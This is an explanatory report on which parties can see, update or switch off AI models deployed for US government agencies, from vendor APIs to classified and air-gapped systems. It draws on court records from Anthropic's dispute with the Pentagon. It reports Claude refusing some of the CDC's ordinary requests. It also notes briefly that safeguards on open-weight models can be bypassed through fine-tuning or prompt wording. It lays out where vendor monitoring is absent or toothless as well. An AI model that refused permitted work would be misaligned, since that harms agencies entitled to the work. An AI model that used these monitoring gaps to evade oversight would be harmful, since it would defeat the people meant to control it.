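# Who can switch off a government's AI: vendor control over hosted, government-cloud and air-gapped models

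## Background: where a government's AI model runs and who can reach it

When a government agency uses a commercial AI model, several organisations share the work of running it. The vendor, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, trains and supplies the model. The operator manages the computers the model runs on, and may be the vendor, a cloud company, a contractor or the agency itself. Many defence systems also involve an integrator, a contractor such as the data-analysis company Palantir, which builds the model into a larger product for the agency's staff. Any of these parties may be able to monitor the model's use, change the model or switch it off, depending mostly on where it runs.

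The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, buys AI models for both unclassified and classified networks. By May 2026, more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its portal for unclassified work, according to the department. By the end of August, the portal offered Grok and ChatGPT alongside Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The department has also agreed with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. Anthropic was not among them, although its model Claude was already running on such networks inside Maven, a Palantir toolkit, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

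### The parts of a deployed model

In a working system, "the model" is a set of parts, and different organisations can hold different parts.

A model's weights are the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a usable copy and enough suitable hardware can run the model. Training also teaches the model to refuse some requests, and this behaviour is stored in the weights, so it is present on whatever machine runs them. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on these open-weight models, says that nobody can recall the weights after release, and that users can get past the built-in safeguards by training the model further or by wording their prompts to defeat them.

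The weights file does nothing until a server loads it. The server takes in a request (the prompt), uses the weights to compute an answer and sends it back. The operator can filter and monitor this exchange with a safety stack, which is software separate from the weights. Much of the stack may be classifiers, which are models that score prompts or answers for signs of forbidden use. Anthropic makes its classifiers by prompting or specially training versions of Claude, and combines them with human review. Because the stack is separate, an operator can run the same weights with all of it, some of it or none.

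Vendors combine different kinds of safeguards because each kind fails fairly often. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this defence in depth and places safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after deployment. In the tests it describes, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got through about half the time.

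The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), sorted the protections for the commercial version of Claude slightly differently, into training, real-time safeguards and a usage policy. The usage policy is a contract term that states what the customer may not do with the model. It has no technical effect unless another part of the system enforces it.

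The rest of the deployment consists of accounts, logs and a supply of new versions. Accounts determine who may send requests. Logs record requests and responses, sometimes with the classifiers' scores. New versions come from outside the running system. The vendor trains a successor, then somebody tests it and somebody installs it.

### Seeing, updating and revoking

Control over a deployed model consists of three powers: seeing how people use it, updating the model or its safeguards, and revoking access. Each power acts on different parts of the system, so a company can hold one and lack the others.

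A vendor can see how a government uses its model through the logs and any monitor that reads requests as they pass. Without access to either, the vendor learns about use only from what the customer chooses to report, however well it understands its own model.

An update can change either the filters around a model or the model itself. The operator of a safety stack can adjust a filter without changing the weights, but changing the model's trained behaviour requires a new weights file. According to evidence before the California court, Anthropic updates Claude by training a new model that completely replaces the old one, rather than by modifying it like ordinary software. A vendor may therefore be able to make a new version but not install it. An agency with a private copy of the weights decides what to install but relies on the vendor to produce it.

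The term "off switch" covers any power that stops a deployed model from being used, which hides differences in how that power works and who holds it. Access can be revoked through the accounts, the servers or the licence, and different organisations may control each of these. A cloud company can stop the server a model runs on even if it could not have trained the model itself, and a vendor can close an account even if it has agreed not to store that account's prompts.

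### Clearances and impact levels

Secrecy rules limit who may have access to the machines. According to the broadcaster DW, the US government sorts sensitive information into three main levels: confidential, secret and top secret. Both individuals and companies need a security clearance to work with such information. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance from the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency after 18 months of vetting. The clearance allows the company to support classified projects but does not connect it to any classified network. The court record that describes the clearance also establishes that Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts to Claude.

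For cloud systems the Pentagon uses a further scale, the impact level, usually shortened to IL. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's computing, defines four of them in its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025):

- IL2 is for unclassified information that needs no special controls.
- IL4 is for controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the government still restricts.
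- IL5 is for controlled unclassified information that needs more protection, and includes unclassified national security systems.
- IL6 is for classified information up to secret.

DISA's guide covers missions only up to secret and leaves those above it to other policies. In its 2026 announcements, the Pentagon uses "IL7," which Breaking Defense calls a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

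The rules are stricter at higher levels. At IL2, the agency's users reach the cloud through the cloud company's internet connection and rely on the company's defences. From IL4 upward, traffic passes through a Pentagon-owned access point, and administrators must be "US persons", a legal category that includes US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents. At IL6, the cloud must be isolated or connect only to secret networks.

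An impact level classifies the data and the environment that holds it. It doesn't specify who runs the safety stack, who reads the logs or whether the vendor has any role after delivery. The approval also applies to particular cloud services. Google's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*, for example, covers IL5 work on specified Google Cloud products and requires customers to use a Google configuration called Assured Workloads. Two deployments at the same level can therefore divide control over the model quite differently.

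### One request through four arrangements

Suppose an analyst pastes in a field report and asks for a one-page summary. The table shows how each of the main arrangements handles that request, ordered by how far away the vendor is, nearest first. The entries describe the usual case, and a contract can change most of them.

| Arrangement | Machines the request crosses | Who could read it | Who could block it | Who could close the account |
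|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-hosted access | The agency's, then the vendor's | The agency; the vendor's monitors and sometimes its staff | The agency; the vendor | The agency; the vendor |
| Dedicated government cloud | The agency's, then the cloud company's | The agency; the cloud company within limits; the vendor if the model's terms require sharing | The agency; the cloud company | The agency; the cloud company |
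| Classified cloud | The agency's, then an operator's machines on a classified network | The agency; cleared staff of the operator or integrator, as far as their access goes | The agency; the operator; the integrator | The agency; the operator; the integrator |
| On-premises, air-gapped | Only machines on the agency's site | The agency; any contractor that runs the machines | The agency; that contractor | The agency; that contractor |

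In every row the model may also refuse, since the refusals are in the weights.

With **vendor-hosted access**, which programmers know as an API, the analyst's text leaves the agency's network and goes to servers the vendor controls, where the vendor runs the full safety stack. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may contain prompts, answers and classifier results. Customers can apply to have their content left out of the logs, but OpenAI can withdraw this option for a particular model and customer, after written notice, where that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then review content that the classifiers flag.

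The vendor may still not know who the analyst is. Anthropic lets customers choose whether to send an identifier for each user, and recommends scrambling any they send. Without one, the vendor can see that something in an agency's traffic looks like a violation but not which employee typed it. The vendor must then act against the whole account or leave enforcement to the agency. Under its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic can warn the customer or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate the customer's access. The company may also write looser or different restrictions into contracts with certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate.

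**Dedicated government cloud.** The model's weights are held in data centres that a cloud company reserves for government customers, and the vendor need not handle the requests. On Bedrock, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) service for renting out many vendors' models, vendors cannot enter the accounts where their models run, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. However, AWS now offers certain models only to customers who let it share their prompts and answers with the vendor. The cloud company can also police use on the vendor's behalf. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for automated checks against the vendors' terms as well as its own. When the vendor is also the cloud company, as with Gemini on Google's cloud, any separation between the two roles is internal to one company.

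How much of the system the cloud company controls depends on what the agency rents. According to DISA, when an agency rents finished software, the cloud company secures everything from the physical network up to the application. When it rents bare infrastructure, the agency secures the operating systems and everything it installs on them. A ready-made model service counts as finished software. An agency that loads model weights onto rented machines is using bare infrastructure, and could choose its own safety software.

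DISA also requires that the agency be able to encrypt its stored data with keys that it alone controls. The agency can then make its stored records unreadable by destroying a key, without the cloud company's help. Encryption protects logs and files on disk, but it does less for the analyst's prompt during the seconds when the model is processing it, because the server ordinarily has to hold the text in readable form to compute an answer.

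**Classified cloud.** A cloud company may run a separate set of machines for secret work. Microsoft, in *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, describes such a cloud as a closed environment whose only outside connection is to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for secret data. The infrastructure is physically separate from that of customers outside the federal government, and US citizens with security clearances operate it. The analyst's request stays on this network, so a vendor's ordinary monitoring team, working from an office with an internet connection, can't reach it.

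If the analyst works in a product like Maven, the integrator's software receives the request first and passes it to the model, so the integrator may be able to record or stop the request even where the vendor cannot. In the Pentagon's use of Claude, Anthropic's part ended when it handed the model over to the department or its main contractor. DISA expects that any of the cloud company, the agency's administrators or a separate Pentagon cybersecurity team may be the first to notice a security incident, and requires them to investigate together. Those teams look for intrusions and data leaks, but a use that breaks the vendor's policy may not look like either.

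**On-premises, air-gapped machines.** An air-gapped system has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Google made Gemini generally available in this form in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Under Google's installation instructions, somebody downloads the software on a connected machine, copies it to a portable drive and carries the drive inside. They also compare a checksum, a short code computed from the files, to check that nothing changed on the way. Google advertises the larger, rack-mounted version as ["built to remain disconnected in perpetuity"](Google).

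 Google never needs to connect to it again for the system to go on running.

Inside an air-gapped system, the powers that a vendor would hold over its own service pass to whoever fills the local roles. In Google's description, an infrastructure operator watches security alerts and installs updates, while platform administrators manage identities, control access and view logs, so they can close an analyst's account. The operator can be someone other than Google or the agency. Google's *Shared responsibility model* lists Google and the operator separately and makes some of the operator's duties depend on the contract. DISA also counts space in a commercial data centre as "on-premises", provided that Pentagon personnel and security policies directly control that space.

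Some products fall between these arrangements. Google also offers Gemini on dedicated machines that are near the analyst and connected to the customer's local network, but that Google manages itself. Google and the customer control Google's portable air-gapped appliance at different times. Google's staff install the system before delivery, the customer's administrators add users and grant permissions while they have the device, and Google's staff wipe it when the customer returns it.

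### Three meanings of "kill switch"

Arguments about whether a vendor has a "kill switch" often confuse a remote command, a refusal to supply anything further, and a legal right to terminate. These differ in how quickly they take effect and in what they require from the government.

A remote command takes effect when the vendor gives it, and it requires a live connection to something the vendor controls, such as an account or a server. Vendors routinely use this power over services they host. For example, OpenAI shut down its hosted video-generation service on 24 September 2026, and no customer had a copy of the model to run instead. Pentagon officials attributed the same power to Anthropic in March 2026, when they warned that it might "disable" its model during military operations. The California court found nothing in the record to show that Anthropic had a technical means of doing so.

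A vendor can withhold future versions and support without any connection to the government's system. The installed copy keeps working, but its users lose the next model, and perhaps security patches and the engineers who knew how to fix it. The pressure on the agency builds over months, and its strength depends on how quickly the agency's needs change and whether a rival vendor can step in. An agency satisfied with its current model may barely notice the loss.

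A legal right to terminate lets a vendor withdraw the customer's permission to use a model, but exercising it does not disable the model. Google's terms for air-gapped software, for example, grant a non-transferable licence for a limited term. When such a licence ends, the agency may no longer run the software, but the weights remain on its disks until someone there removes them. A vendor that cannot see into the system cannot check whether the agency has removed them, so it has to rely on the agency's word, an inspection right if the contract contains one, or a court.

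## Commercial models and government clouds: the CDC's refusals, Bedrock, Azure and GenAI.mil

In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic also makes Claude Gov, which has fewer safeguards and is intended for national security customers, but the CDC did not have it. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government and unnamed "third-party partners" to make the model usable for the agency's work, according to the August 2026 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

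Government lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly when they defended the ban on Anthropic's products. The judge found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought anyone had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently, or that it was unhappy with the fix. On that account, the incident happened because a specialist agency had bought a general product that came with the vendor's default settings.

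### Which layer refused, and through whose service

Commercial Claude has three layers of protection, but only its training and real-time safeguards can stop a request. Anthropic trains the model with alignment techniques meant to make it follow human values and intentions more reliably. The real-time safeguards detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. The third layer is the usage policy, under which customers agree not to use Claude for certain applications that it was not developed for or is not ready for. The policy may guide what the other two layers look for.

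A refusal by the model and a block by a safeguard may look much the same to the user, but they need different fixes. The vendor can loosen a safeguard filter for one customer. To address a trained refusal without training a new model, the vendor or a partner can try adding standing instructions that explain who the user is, or can switch the customer to another model.

The judge did not say which layer had produced the refusals to the CDC. Anthropic described the fix as enabling "use of the model in a manner appropriate to the CDC's mission and expertise", which suggests that the agency kept the same model and someone changed the settings around it. The fix was not instant; an email in the court record describes the issue as "almost resolved".

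The order also does not name the service through which the CDC reached Claude. The mention of partners suggests an intermediary, such as a cloud company or a contractor. The CDC's parent department, Health and Human Services, had an "enterprise Claude" to disable when agencies removed Anthropic's products in early 2026, but that does not establish how the CDC connected the year before.

The missing name matters because the CDC's route to Claude determines who could see the refusals, change the safeguards or cut off access. If the CDC had an account directly with Anthropic, Anthropic's monitors could have seen the refused prompts, and the company could have adjusted its safeguards or closed the account. If the CDC used a cloud company's model service, Anthropic would probably have heard about the refusals from the agency or the cloud company, and the cloud company could have cut off access.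 On either route, only Anthropic could train a replacement model, and the CDC could stop using Claude whenever it chose.

### How a cloud company takes over from the vendor

When an agency moves from the vendor's own service to a model service in a dedicated government cloud, control passes to the cloud company in stages:

1. The vendor delivers a finished model, and the cloud company installs a copy on its own machines.
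2. The agency opens an account with the cloud company and sends its requests there. The requests no longer cross the vendor's servers, so they do not appear in the vendor's logs.
3. The cloud company runs the filters and the monitoring. It may do this partly to satisfy the vendor's terms, but its own systems and staff do the work.
4. After the vendor trains a new version, the cloud company decides when government customers can have it and when the old version goes.
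5. If the agency breaks the rules, the cloud company suspends the account.

The vendor also keeps its contract with the cloud company, which can set conditions for anyone who wants to use the current model.

The same transfer happens when a bank rents a model from a commercial cloud. A model used through a government cloud account may run outside that cloud. In 2023, Microsoft let agencies keep their applications and data in Azure Government, its dedicated government cloud, while their queries went over an encrypted network to OpenAI models in its commercial cloud. The Azure OpenAI service became available in Azure Government itself in February 2024, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI service is now available in Azure Government* (2024).

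### Amazon Bedrock: the vendor sets conditions and AWS enforces them

Anthropic normally cannot read what customers ask Claude on Bedrock, because vendors cannot enter the Bedrock accounts where their models run and requests stay on AWS's network.

AWS made an exception in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. At launch, AWS offered these models only to customers who turned on the "provider_data_share" setting. Their prompts and answers then went to Anthropic and were kept for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

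Some security specialists objected. According to Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock*, regulated organisations had chosen Bedrock because the vendors never saw their data. AWS warned that data would leave its security boundary under the new arrangement, but according to Anthropic's support article, the retained data would be inside the customer's AWS environment. Securosis thought both could be true if the data stayed in AWS storage while Anthropic's classifiers and a few approved reviewers read it there. An agency with sensitive prompts would have been less concerned about where they were stored than about vendor employees reading them.

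Securosis also criticised the setting because anyone with a suitable key could turn on sharing for a whole account with a single command, possibly before the organisation's security team knew the option existed.

AWS has since reversed the arrangement. In later documentation, AWS describes sharing with vendors as a legacy setting and says that it no longer passes on content, even for customers who still have the setting turned on. A newer setting, "aws_review", allows AWS's own staff to carry out the human review that some vendors demand as a condition of access. What AWS keeps now depends on the model:

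| Model on Bedrock | What AWS keeps to detect abuse | Who may examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | AWS's automated checks; AWS staff, if a classifier flags the content |
| OpenAI's models, apart from its open-weight ones | Prompts and answers that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days | AWS's automated checks |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | Nobody |

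Anthropic no longer sees the prompts but still helps decide how closely AWS monitors them. AWS requires human review for Fable 5 because Anthropic insists on it, and Anthropic decides which customers may use Claude models with no data retention. AWS says customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are exempt from retention until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep their traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks, although it plans to let them hold the encryption keys and provide the storage themselves.

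An agency can refuse these conditions and keep its prompts private, but it cannot use Fable 5 if it does. It can set retention to "none" across its accounts and add an organisation-wide rule that prevents staff from changing the setting. Bedrock then rejects every request to a model that requires retention. These are Bedrock's general rules. AWS cautions that its services can vary by region, so its government regions may offer different models or settings.

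A Bedrock customer can still face refusals like the CDC's. According to AWS's June documentation, when a safety classifier declines a request to Fable 5, the customer can send it to Opus 4.8 instead, under that model's data rules. Now that AWS has stopped sharing content, Anthropic would not see the declined prompt, so the agency itself would have to report the problem to AWS or Anthropic.

Anthropic trains new model versions for Bedrock, and AWS deploys them. AWS also has the most direct power to revoke access. If its systems find a possible violation, it may email the account's contact address to ask how the customer is using the service. AWS can suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the terms or does not reply.

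A vendor that wanted to stop its model on Bedrock would need AWS to act. But the vendor can withdraw a model from the market, and a government can force it to. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that effectively made Anthropic deactivate both, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. An agency that depends on a commercial model may therefore lose access because of a decision by another part of its own government. AWS's later documentation again describes Fable 5 as available to customers.

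### Azure OpenAI: Microsoft as the monitor

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own cloud through a service called Azure OpenAI. Microsoft states that customers' prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI. The models do not interact with any service that OpenAI operates, such as ChatGPT or OpenAI's own API.

This promise applies to models that Microsoft sells as "Azure Direct Models", which include OpenAI's. Other models in the same catalogue can work differently. Claude, for example, runs on infrastructure that Anthropic manages. An agency therefore can't tell who handles its prompts just from knowing that it bought the model through Microsoft's catalogue.

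Microsoft checks use of the OpenAI models in two ways. Content filters examine each prompt and answer in real time and can block harmful material. Abuse monitoring looks for recurring behaviour that suggests a customer is breaking the terms. If algorithms detect such behaviour, the system may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. By default, AI models review the sample first, and people then review it if necessary.

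The human reviewers are authorised Microsoft employees who work from secured computers. They can open only content that the system has flagged or that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern, and a team manager must approve each request for access. OpenAI's staff have no part in this process, so Microsoft applies its own code of conduct and product terms to a model that OpenAI trained.

Some customers can reduce this oversight. According to Microsoft, every customer can adjust how severe content must be before the filters act, but customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or fully off or to change abuse monitoring. Only customers managed by a Microsoft account team or enrolled in an eligible programme may apply, and some advanced models have stricter criteria for turning the monitoring off.

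When Microsoft approves an agency for modified monitoring, it stops storing the agency's prompts for human review. The agency can confirm this in its account settings, where "ContentLogging" is then set to "false". Automated review may continue, and if it finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can limit the agency's access. Microsoft may also ask the agency to accept human review again to avoid further limits, which can include suspension.

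#### What differs in Azure Government

In Azure Government, the agency also takes over part of the monitoring. Microsoft said in 2025 documentation that not all of its abuse-monitoring features were active there, and it made customers responsible for reasonable measures to detect and limit misuse. The content filters were on by default, but an agency could apply to change them. No Azure OpenAI feature available in the government cloud at that time stored customer data, so Microsoft's reviewers would have had no stored prompts to consult.

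OpenAI can't see an agency's requests because Microsoft hosts the model, and Microsoft doesn't run its full monitoring because the customer is a government. If an employee misuses the model in a way the filters miss, the agency itself has to notice.

These details may have changed. A later Microsoft page on models in Azure Government no longer compares monitoring features. In September 2026, Microsoft added three GPT-5.6 models and a service for building AI agents, according to its *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026). Agents often need to store a history of their work, so the earlier statement that nothing stores customer data may no longer hold. An agency would need to check Microsoft's current terms before relying on that statement.

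#### A model with an expiry date

Microsoft also controls when an agency's model changes. Once a model is generally available in Azure Government, its weights stay fixed. Microsoft may patch security flaws in the surrounding software, but the patches do not change the model's answers. An agency that tests a model can therefore expect it to stay the same for a while.

Microsoft closes a model to new customers 12 months after its launch in the commercial cloud and normally retires it at 18 months, after which every request to it fails with an error. Agencies with active deployments receive notices at least 60 and 30 days before retirement. A replacement usually becomes available in Azure Government only about 30 days before the old model is retired. Agencies can try it in the commercial cloud roughly 90 days ahead, but they may not be allowed to use their restricted data there.

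When Microsoft retires a model, it automatically moves agencies on standard deployments to a newer one if a matching model is available. When it retired a May 2024 version of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it moved these customers to GPT-4.1 where it could. Agencies that had reserved computing capacity had to switch themselves.

Microsoft can switch off an agency's model on a date it set when the model launched, even if the agency is content with the model and fully complies with the terms. OpenAI makes the successor, but it cannot install it in Azure Government or keep the old version running there. The agency can stop using a model early but cannot keep it longer than Microsoft allows.

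### GenAI.mil: a portal that the customer controls

Unlike Bedrock and Azure, GenAI.mil belongs to its customer, the Pentagon, which uses it as a portal to AI models for unclassified work. The portal opened in December 2025 with Gemini as its only model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). The Department of War reported that it passed one million users within two months (*GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*). By the start of July 2026, it had almost 1.7 million (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

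On 31 August 2026, the Pentagon added two more choices, ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok, under the name Starshield AI. ChatGPT Mil is OpenAI's version for the department, with chat, files, projects and custom assistants for paperwork-heavy tasks in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Vincent reported that both are cleared for IL5, as Gemini is, so staff can use them with sensitive unclassified data.

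#### Who hosts the models

Gemini on GenAI.mil is a Google Cloud product, so Google is both the model vendor and the cloud provider. Only Google's internal rules and its contract can separate the people who train Gemini from those who run it for the Pentagon.

The operators of the other two models, ChatGPT Mil and Grok, are harder to identify. The Department of War describes ChatGPT Mil as "housed on GenAI.mil". According to Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military*, OpenAI has said that the data stays inside the government environment and that it will not use the data to train its public or commercial models. These descriptions could be true whether OpenAI, a cloud company or a contractor runs the servers. Grok's IL5 clearance does not show who operates that model either.

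OpenAI's promise not to train on the data does not rule out someone at the company seeing it. A monitor can read a prompt inside a government environment without sending it out or using it for training. Neowin reported that the portal's models would have safeguards "at the model and platform level". This phrase covers both trained refusals and filters but does not specify who reads the alerts.

The Pentagon is better placed to see how people use the models, since its personnel log on through its own portal. It could record each request before passing it to any of the three models. Whether the vendors also receive usage data depends on contract terms that are mostly secret. Through a lawsuit, reporters obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the Pentagon's deals with four AI companies. Officials blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of an OpenAI contract amendment,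 according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. That amendment concerns OpenAI's work on classified networks, so even the full text might not show what vendors receive from GenAI.mil.

#### Who can update or remove a model

Vendors produce new versions for GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon decides whether to admit them. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the company's plans for the portal on 9 February 2026, but users had to wait until the end of August. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports months of security testing in between. If the department tests updates as thoroughly as it tested the first version, a vendor trying to slip an unwelcome change into the portal's model would have to get it past similar testing.

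The Pentagon can also keep a model off the portal entirely, as it did with Claude, although officials had said in December 2025 that Claude would join. Claude had already been authorised for IL4 and IL5 work in June 2025, and the dispute was over Anthropic's usage policy, not data-security clearance. According to the California court, the department told Anthropic in the autumn of 2025 to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

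In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Neowin reported that OpenAI's safeguards on GenAI.mil are meant to support all lawful uses. Of the three layers that protect the commercial version of Claude, such a clause directly affects the usage policy, which can then forbid little that is legal. Training and filters may still block a request, as the CDC found. A military user whose request is refused could then argue that the product doesn't support what the vendor promised.

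Once a model is on the portal, the Pentagon can remove it for everyone by taking it off the menu. The government's central purchasing agency did this on its own AI portal, USAi, when it suspended all Anthropic models in February 2026. The company that runs a model's servers could also stop it, whether or not the contract allows it. A vendor that doesn't run the servers would have to persuade the company that does to stop the model, or stop supplying new versions.

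The August additions reduced the effect of any such withdrawal. Until then, Google was the portal's only supplier, so losing Gemini would have left users with no model. Now two others would remain. A department official told Vincent that the aim was an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on a single supplier. Having three models only partly achieves this, because although a user who wants a summary can switch in seconds, an office that has built its routine work around custom assistants in ChatGPT Mil would have to rebuild them elsewhere.

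## Claude on classified networks: a model its maker cannot reach

The Pentagon kept Claude off GenAI.mil, but US intelligence and defence agencies had been using the model elsewhere since 2024. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that his company was the first frontier AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. He said national security agencies used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation.

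In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, through platforms belonging to Anthropic's partners. The details of such an arrangement would normally stay secret, but a lawsuit made these public. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, Anthropic sued, and both sides had to tell judges who could access the model.

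### Where the technical facts come from

Most of them come from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who set them out in a declaration, a written statement made under penalty of perjury. Anthropic filed a first Ramasamy declaration on 9 March 2026, the day it sued, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The California judge's August order relies on a later one.

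Ramasamy works for Anthropic, which expected the Pentagon's actions to cost it billions of dollars in 2026, so the declaration needs outside support. The best support is the government's failure to contradict it. The Pentagon and its contractors run the machines, and an access log or an engineer's testimony could have shown that Ramasamy was wrong. The government offered no such evidence to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, which called Anthropic's evidence on this point unrebutted.

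Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told the court about an audit of the department's existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions. Government lawyers did not claim the audit had found any. They relied on Ramasamy's account of pre-deployment testing in their own motion.

"Unrebutted" applies only to the California case. In a parallel case before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, Michael filed another declaration listing ways Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) denies that any of these claims has a basis in fact. On the claim about its engineers with security clearances, the company replied that only the Pentagon could give them access to a deployed model, and that they would work under Pentagon oversight. By this account, Anthropic cannot reach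 a deployed model from outside, but its staff can work on one if the Pentagon lets them.

Anthropic's lawyers also limited their claim to "existing arrangements". A vendor could monitor a large language model on a classified network if the customer agreed to connect the vendor's systems and give its staff security clearances. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon has different terms.

### From delivery to daily use

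Anthropic trains a Claude Gov model and provides it to the Pentagon or to a main defence contractor. According to Ramasamy, the company's role in deployment ends there, and neither side disputed this in California.

The cloud provider and the Pentagon then check the model's security and evaluate its behaviour. To evaluate behaviour, they send the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with a baseline for the model and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. The model goes into operational use only after approval.

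From then on, by Ramasamy's account, Anthropic has none of the three powers over the running copy:

- **Seeing.** Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts. It also cannot operate or consult any classifiers, or any probes (tools that read a model's internal activity for signs of trouble), on the Pentagon's systems.
- **Updating.** Its staff cannot log in to change the model, and the company cannot push a change to it from outside.
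- **Revoking.** It has no back door and no remote kill switch.

The deployed model's weights also stay as they were on the day of installation. Answering prompts does not retrain the model, and Anthropic has no way to send it anything. Michael therefore misdescribed the system when warning, in a memo of 2 March 2026, of "drift", in which Claude might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

A static model's weights stay the same, but its answers can still change if, for example, an integrator rewrites its standing instructions or attaches different documents. The model also goes out of date, because it has no information about events after its training unless a user supplies it. In both cases, the people who run the system control the remedy.

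Each new version of Claude is a complete replacement, so the cloud provider and the Pentagon test it again from the start. The Pentagon can decline the new version and keep using the copy it has. Anthropic said it can influence the Pentagon's use of a model "only prior to operational deployment".

### The safeguards left on Claude Gov

Claude Gov keeps something of each of commercial Claude's three layers of protection, but Anthropic loses much of its ability to act on them.

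| Layer | Commercial Claude on Anthropic's own service | Claude Gov on the Pentagon's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to refuse some requests | Anthropic trains it to handle classified material that the commercial model may refuse |
| Real-time safeguards | They detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene | One monitor records a risk score for prompts and cannot intervene |
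| Usage policy | Anthropic can suspend an account that breaks it | Anthropic cannot see a breach or enforce the policy by technical means |

The monitor scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and a high score does not change the model's answer. Somebody inside the government or at a contractor may be able to read them, but the California court did not say who, or whether anyone does. If the Pentagon reviewed the scores, it might catch an employee misusing the model for private ends. The scores would be much less useful against a programme the Pentagon itself had ordered, because the people reading them would answer to the people who ordered it.

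Trained refusals, by contrast, still work on the Pentagon's systems, and the D.C. Circuit's majority emphasized them in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. His example was that Anthropic has disabled Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic also trains the model on a "constitution", a document of general principles such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy.

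Anthropic still has some influence over a deployed copy, because the effects of its training decisions last for as long as the Pentagon runs that copy. But Anthropic makes those decisions before delivery, and the Pentagon can look for unwanted refusals before it approves the model.

Trained refusals are also a poor safeguard against the two uses Anthropic most wanted to prevent, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. A model can recognise a request for nerve agent instructions from its text. But if an analyst asks Claude to match a list of phone numbers to home addresses, the task might help trace a foreign spy ring, or it might be one of a million similar requests in a domestic surveillance programme. Claude may see only the list and the instruction. Similarly, if Claude identifies a vehicle in a photograph, the result could go to a human officer or straight to a weapon.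 A model trained to refuse all such requests would be of little use for intelligence work.

### What a contract can do without technical enforcement

That leaves the usage policy to cover surveillance and autonomous weapons. By January 2026, the version that the Pentagon's platform partners had agreed to was much looser than the commercial one. It permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

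The California court called this policy "a purely contractual limit" as it applied to the Pentagon's work. To enforce it, Anthropic would first have to learn of a breach from a partner, an official or a journalist, because its own monitoring could not detect one. It would then have to work out who had breached a contract with whom. Michael referred to the terms of Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon's prime contractor, which suggests that a complaint might have to begin with the contractor. Anthropic could protest, sue or refuse to supply the next model, but the installed copy would keep answering prompts in the meantime. A lawsuit would also need evidence of what happened on a classified network.

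A term like this can still restrain people who intend to keep their agreements. A contractor's lawyers may advise against building a forbidden product, and a Pentagon lawyer may tell a commander that a planned use would breach the terms. This only works if someone inside those organizations knows about the restriction and cares about it.

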